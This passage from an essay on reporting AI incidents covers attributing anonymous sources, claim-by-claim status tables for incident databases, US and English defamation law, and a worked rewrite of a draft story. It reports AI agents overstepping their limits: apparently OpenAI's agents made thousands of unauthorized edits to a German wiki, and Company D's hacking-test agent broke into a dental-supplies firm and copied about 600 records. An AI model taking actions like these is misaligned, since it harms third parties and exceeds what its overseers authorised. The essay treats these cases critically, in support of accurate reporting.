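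Changing an accusation can also make an earlier denial look evasive. Reuters' sources said that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. In Fortune, Nolan wrote instead that executives had pressured unnamed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI had denied that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Next to Nolan's version, that denial seems like a way to avoid the question of what the executives did, but Reuters had not reported that executives pressured anyone into silence.

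References to anonymous sources tend to disappear as a story is repeated. Reuters first attributed its claim about OpenAI's prior knowledge to two unnamed people, but its follow-up replaced them with "Reuters has previously reported". The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* then states the claim as fact in its opening sentence. The article is more careful elsewhere, saying that the link between the agents and OpenAI was circumstantial and "should be described that way". It also asks whether OpenAI used what it knew of the wiki when investigating the Hugging Face attack, and admits that The Next Web had not put this question to the company, though it would have been better to do so.

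Journalists should go back to the earliest account of a claim and copy the attribution along with the claim. "Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks" is only slightly longer than "OpenAI had known for weeks".

### Marking allegations in incident databases

Incident databases turn news stories into entries that researchers may count years later, so lost attributions do more damage there. Two of the OECD monitor's AI-written entries date the 2026 wiki episode to 2023 and 2024. Seetharaman and Satter wrote "this spring" and "in May" without giving a year, as news agencies usually do, and the software may have filled in the wrong one. Reporters could help by giving the year once in any story that others are likely to archive.

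The entry that gives 2024 also states, without giving a source, that OpenAI "was aware for weeks". OECD labels the entry as AI-generated, but readers can't tell from the label which details to doubt. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI said the two were unrelated. Someone counting entries could find three wiki incidents instead of one, and could miss the separate attack included in the third entry.

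A database should give each claim its own status, rather than one status for the whole incident. It should also record who made the claim, whether the accused party disputes it, and when an editor last checked. The wiki entry might have looked like this:

| Claim | Status on 4 September 2026 | Status on 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents made thousands of edits to the wiki | Independently found, from public data | Unchanged |
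| The agents were OpenAI's | Inferred by researchers and supported by two anonymous sources | Admitted by OpenAI on 5 September |
| OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks | Alleged by two anonymous sources | Alleged. OpenAI has not said when it found out |
| The agents tried to hack the site | One expert's opinion, disputed by OpenAI | Unchanged |

Old statuses should stay visible so that people can see what was known when. AI can draft the entries, since there are too many stories for a small staff to summarise. But the software should quote the sentence that supports each date and accusation, and an editor should check those sentences before the entry goes live. If the software can't find a sentence giving the year, it should leave the year blank.

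### What defamation law protects

A false statement that damages a company's reputation can lead to a lawsuit. In the United States, how much care a reporter must take depends mostly on who is suing. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this rule to public figures. Both groups must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence.

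OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably count as public figures in a dispute about AI safety, so a newspaper is unlikely to lose a lawsuit over an honest mistake about them. But a reporter who prints a claim she seriously doubts is taking a real risk. The company's lawyers will show the jury any message in which she wrote "we can't stand this up", alongside the headline that presented the claim as fact.

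A small contractor is more likely to be a private figure, and in most states a private figure has to prove only that the reporter was careless. If a newspaper wrongly blames Company D's contractor for the open connection without asking the contractor for its side, it could have a good case, even though Company D might have little chance of winning a suit over a mistake in the same story.

Repeating someone else's accusation is generally as risky as making it. The main exception for court cases is the fair report privilege, which protects an accurate account of official proceedings even if the accusations in them are false. California's version covers fair and true reports of court cases, so a newspaper can safely write that the state alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. It could lose this protection if it wrote that OpenAI's agents had attacked 80 companies, because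 the complaint doesn't include that claim. Using the word "alleges" makes clear that no court has ruled and keeps the sentence within the privilege.

English law is harder on publishers in one respect, because they normally have to prove that a statement was true. But the Defamation Act 2013 gives them a public-interest defence, which can succeed even if the story was wrong. The publisher has to show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Courts make allowance for editorial judgement, but they look at how the reporter checked the story. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the UK Supreme Court indicated that courts will always consider a failure to ask the subject for comment, and that this failure might be enough to defeat the defence.

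English judges distinguish between writing that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate. A publisher that uses truth as a defence has to prove the version it printed. "OpenAI hid the wiki incident" would need evidence that OpenAI decided to hide it, while "there are grounds to investigate what OpenAI knew" would need much less.

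The law does almost nothing to discourage careless claims about the AI itself. Claude can't sue anyone for writing that it lied, so accuracy about a model's beliefs and motives depends on reporters and editors.

### Does caution favour the company?

Critics of careful wording make the serious argument that if reporters print only what they can prove, the developer, which usually holds the evidence, can protect itself by releasing nothing. They also argue that hedges make bad conduct sound doubtful. Reuters published before OpenAI had confirmed anything, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode the next day. If the reporters had waited for proof from inside the company, the public might still not know about it.

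This is a good argument for publishing early, but not for publishing more than the evidence supports. Reuters could run the story when it did because it attributed the uncertain parts. A refusal to answer is also news. "OpenAI would not say when it learned of the incident" is accurate, needs no leaked documents, and puts pressure on the company to give a date.

An overstated story can help the company it covers far more than a cautious one. After Bloomberg's Supermicro story, the argument was mostly about Bloomberg's reporting, and the companies could demand a retraction without answering many questions about their suppliers' security. Similarly, a developer whose agents did break into a hospital's systems would gladly spend the week disproving a headline that said the AI had escaped its cage, rather than answering questions about the break-in.

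Caution favours the company when reporters apply it to only one side or keep it up for too long. In July, several outlets repeated OpenAI's explanation that its agents were "hyperfocused" on solving a test. That explanation deserved as much doubt as any accusation. On 10 September, Axios described the agents on the German wiki as "believed to be OpenAI's", five days after OpenAI had confirmed that they were. The hedge was right on 4 September, but by the 10th it made an admitted fact look uncertain.

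Under these rules, editors will hold back some true stories, sometimes for good, because they have only one nervous source and no documents. Shorter legal deadlines for reporting incidents and protection for employees who speak up would do more to bring these stories out than lower standards in newsrooms.

### Rewriting a paragraph

Suppose a reporter is writing on 25 March, the day after Company D announced that its agent had copied a dental-supplies firm's records. She has seen the firm's access logs and the prompt that Company D gave the agent. She has also put questions to Company D and its contractor. Her first draft reads:

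> A rogue AI escaped from Company D's lab and stole 600 dental patients' records. It believed the firm was fictional, so it had no idea that it was doing anything wrong. A contractor's blunder had let it out. Company D covered up the hack for three weeks. Thousands of other businesses could be next.

Every sentence needs work:

| First draft | What is wrong with it | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI escaped from Company D's lab and stole 600 dental patients' records. | The connection was open, so there was nothing to escape from. "Rogue" hides the fact that Company D was running the agent. The records belonged to the firm's customers. | An AI agent that Company D was testing for hacking ability broke into a dental-supplies firm on 3 March and copied about 600 customer records, the company said. The firm's logs show the same download. |
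| It believed the firm was fictional, so it had no idea that it was doing anything wrong. | This is Company D's theory about the agent's state of mind, and it works as an excuse. | Company D had told the agent that every machine it could reach was fictional. The company says that this misled the agent, but it has not released the transcript. |
| A contractor's blunder had let it out. | It blames one party and leaves out the other. | A contractor had left the test connected to the internet. Company D confirmed that its own staff never checked the connection. The contractor did not respond to questions. |
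| Company D covered up the hack for three weeks. | A cover-up requires knowledge, and the reporter has no evidence that anyone at the company knew before 22 March. | Company D says that it discovered the break-in on 22 March, 19 days after it happened, and told the firm the next day. It would not say why nobody had reviewed the test sooner. |
| Thousands of other businesses could be next. | No source and no evidence. | Company D said that no other organisation was at risk. It would not say how many other tests had used the same connection. |

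The new version is longer and much more damaging to Company D. The first draft blamed a rogue machine and a clumsy contractor, and made only one accusation against the company, which the company could deny. Readers now learn that Company D gave its agent false information, didn't check the connection, took 19 days to notice a break-in and wouldn't answer two obvious questions.

It is also more likely to stay accurate as new facts emerge. When Company D admits in April that its agent had reached a second victim, the reporter will have to add the second victim to her story but won't have to retract anything.
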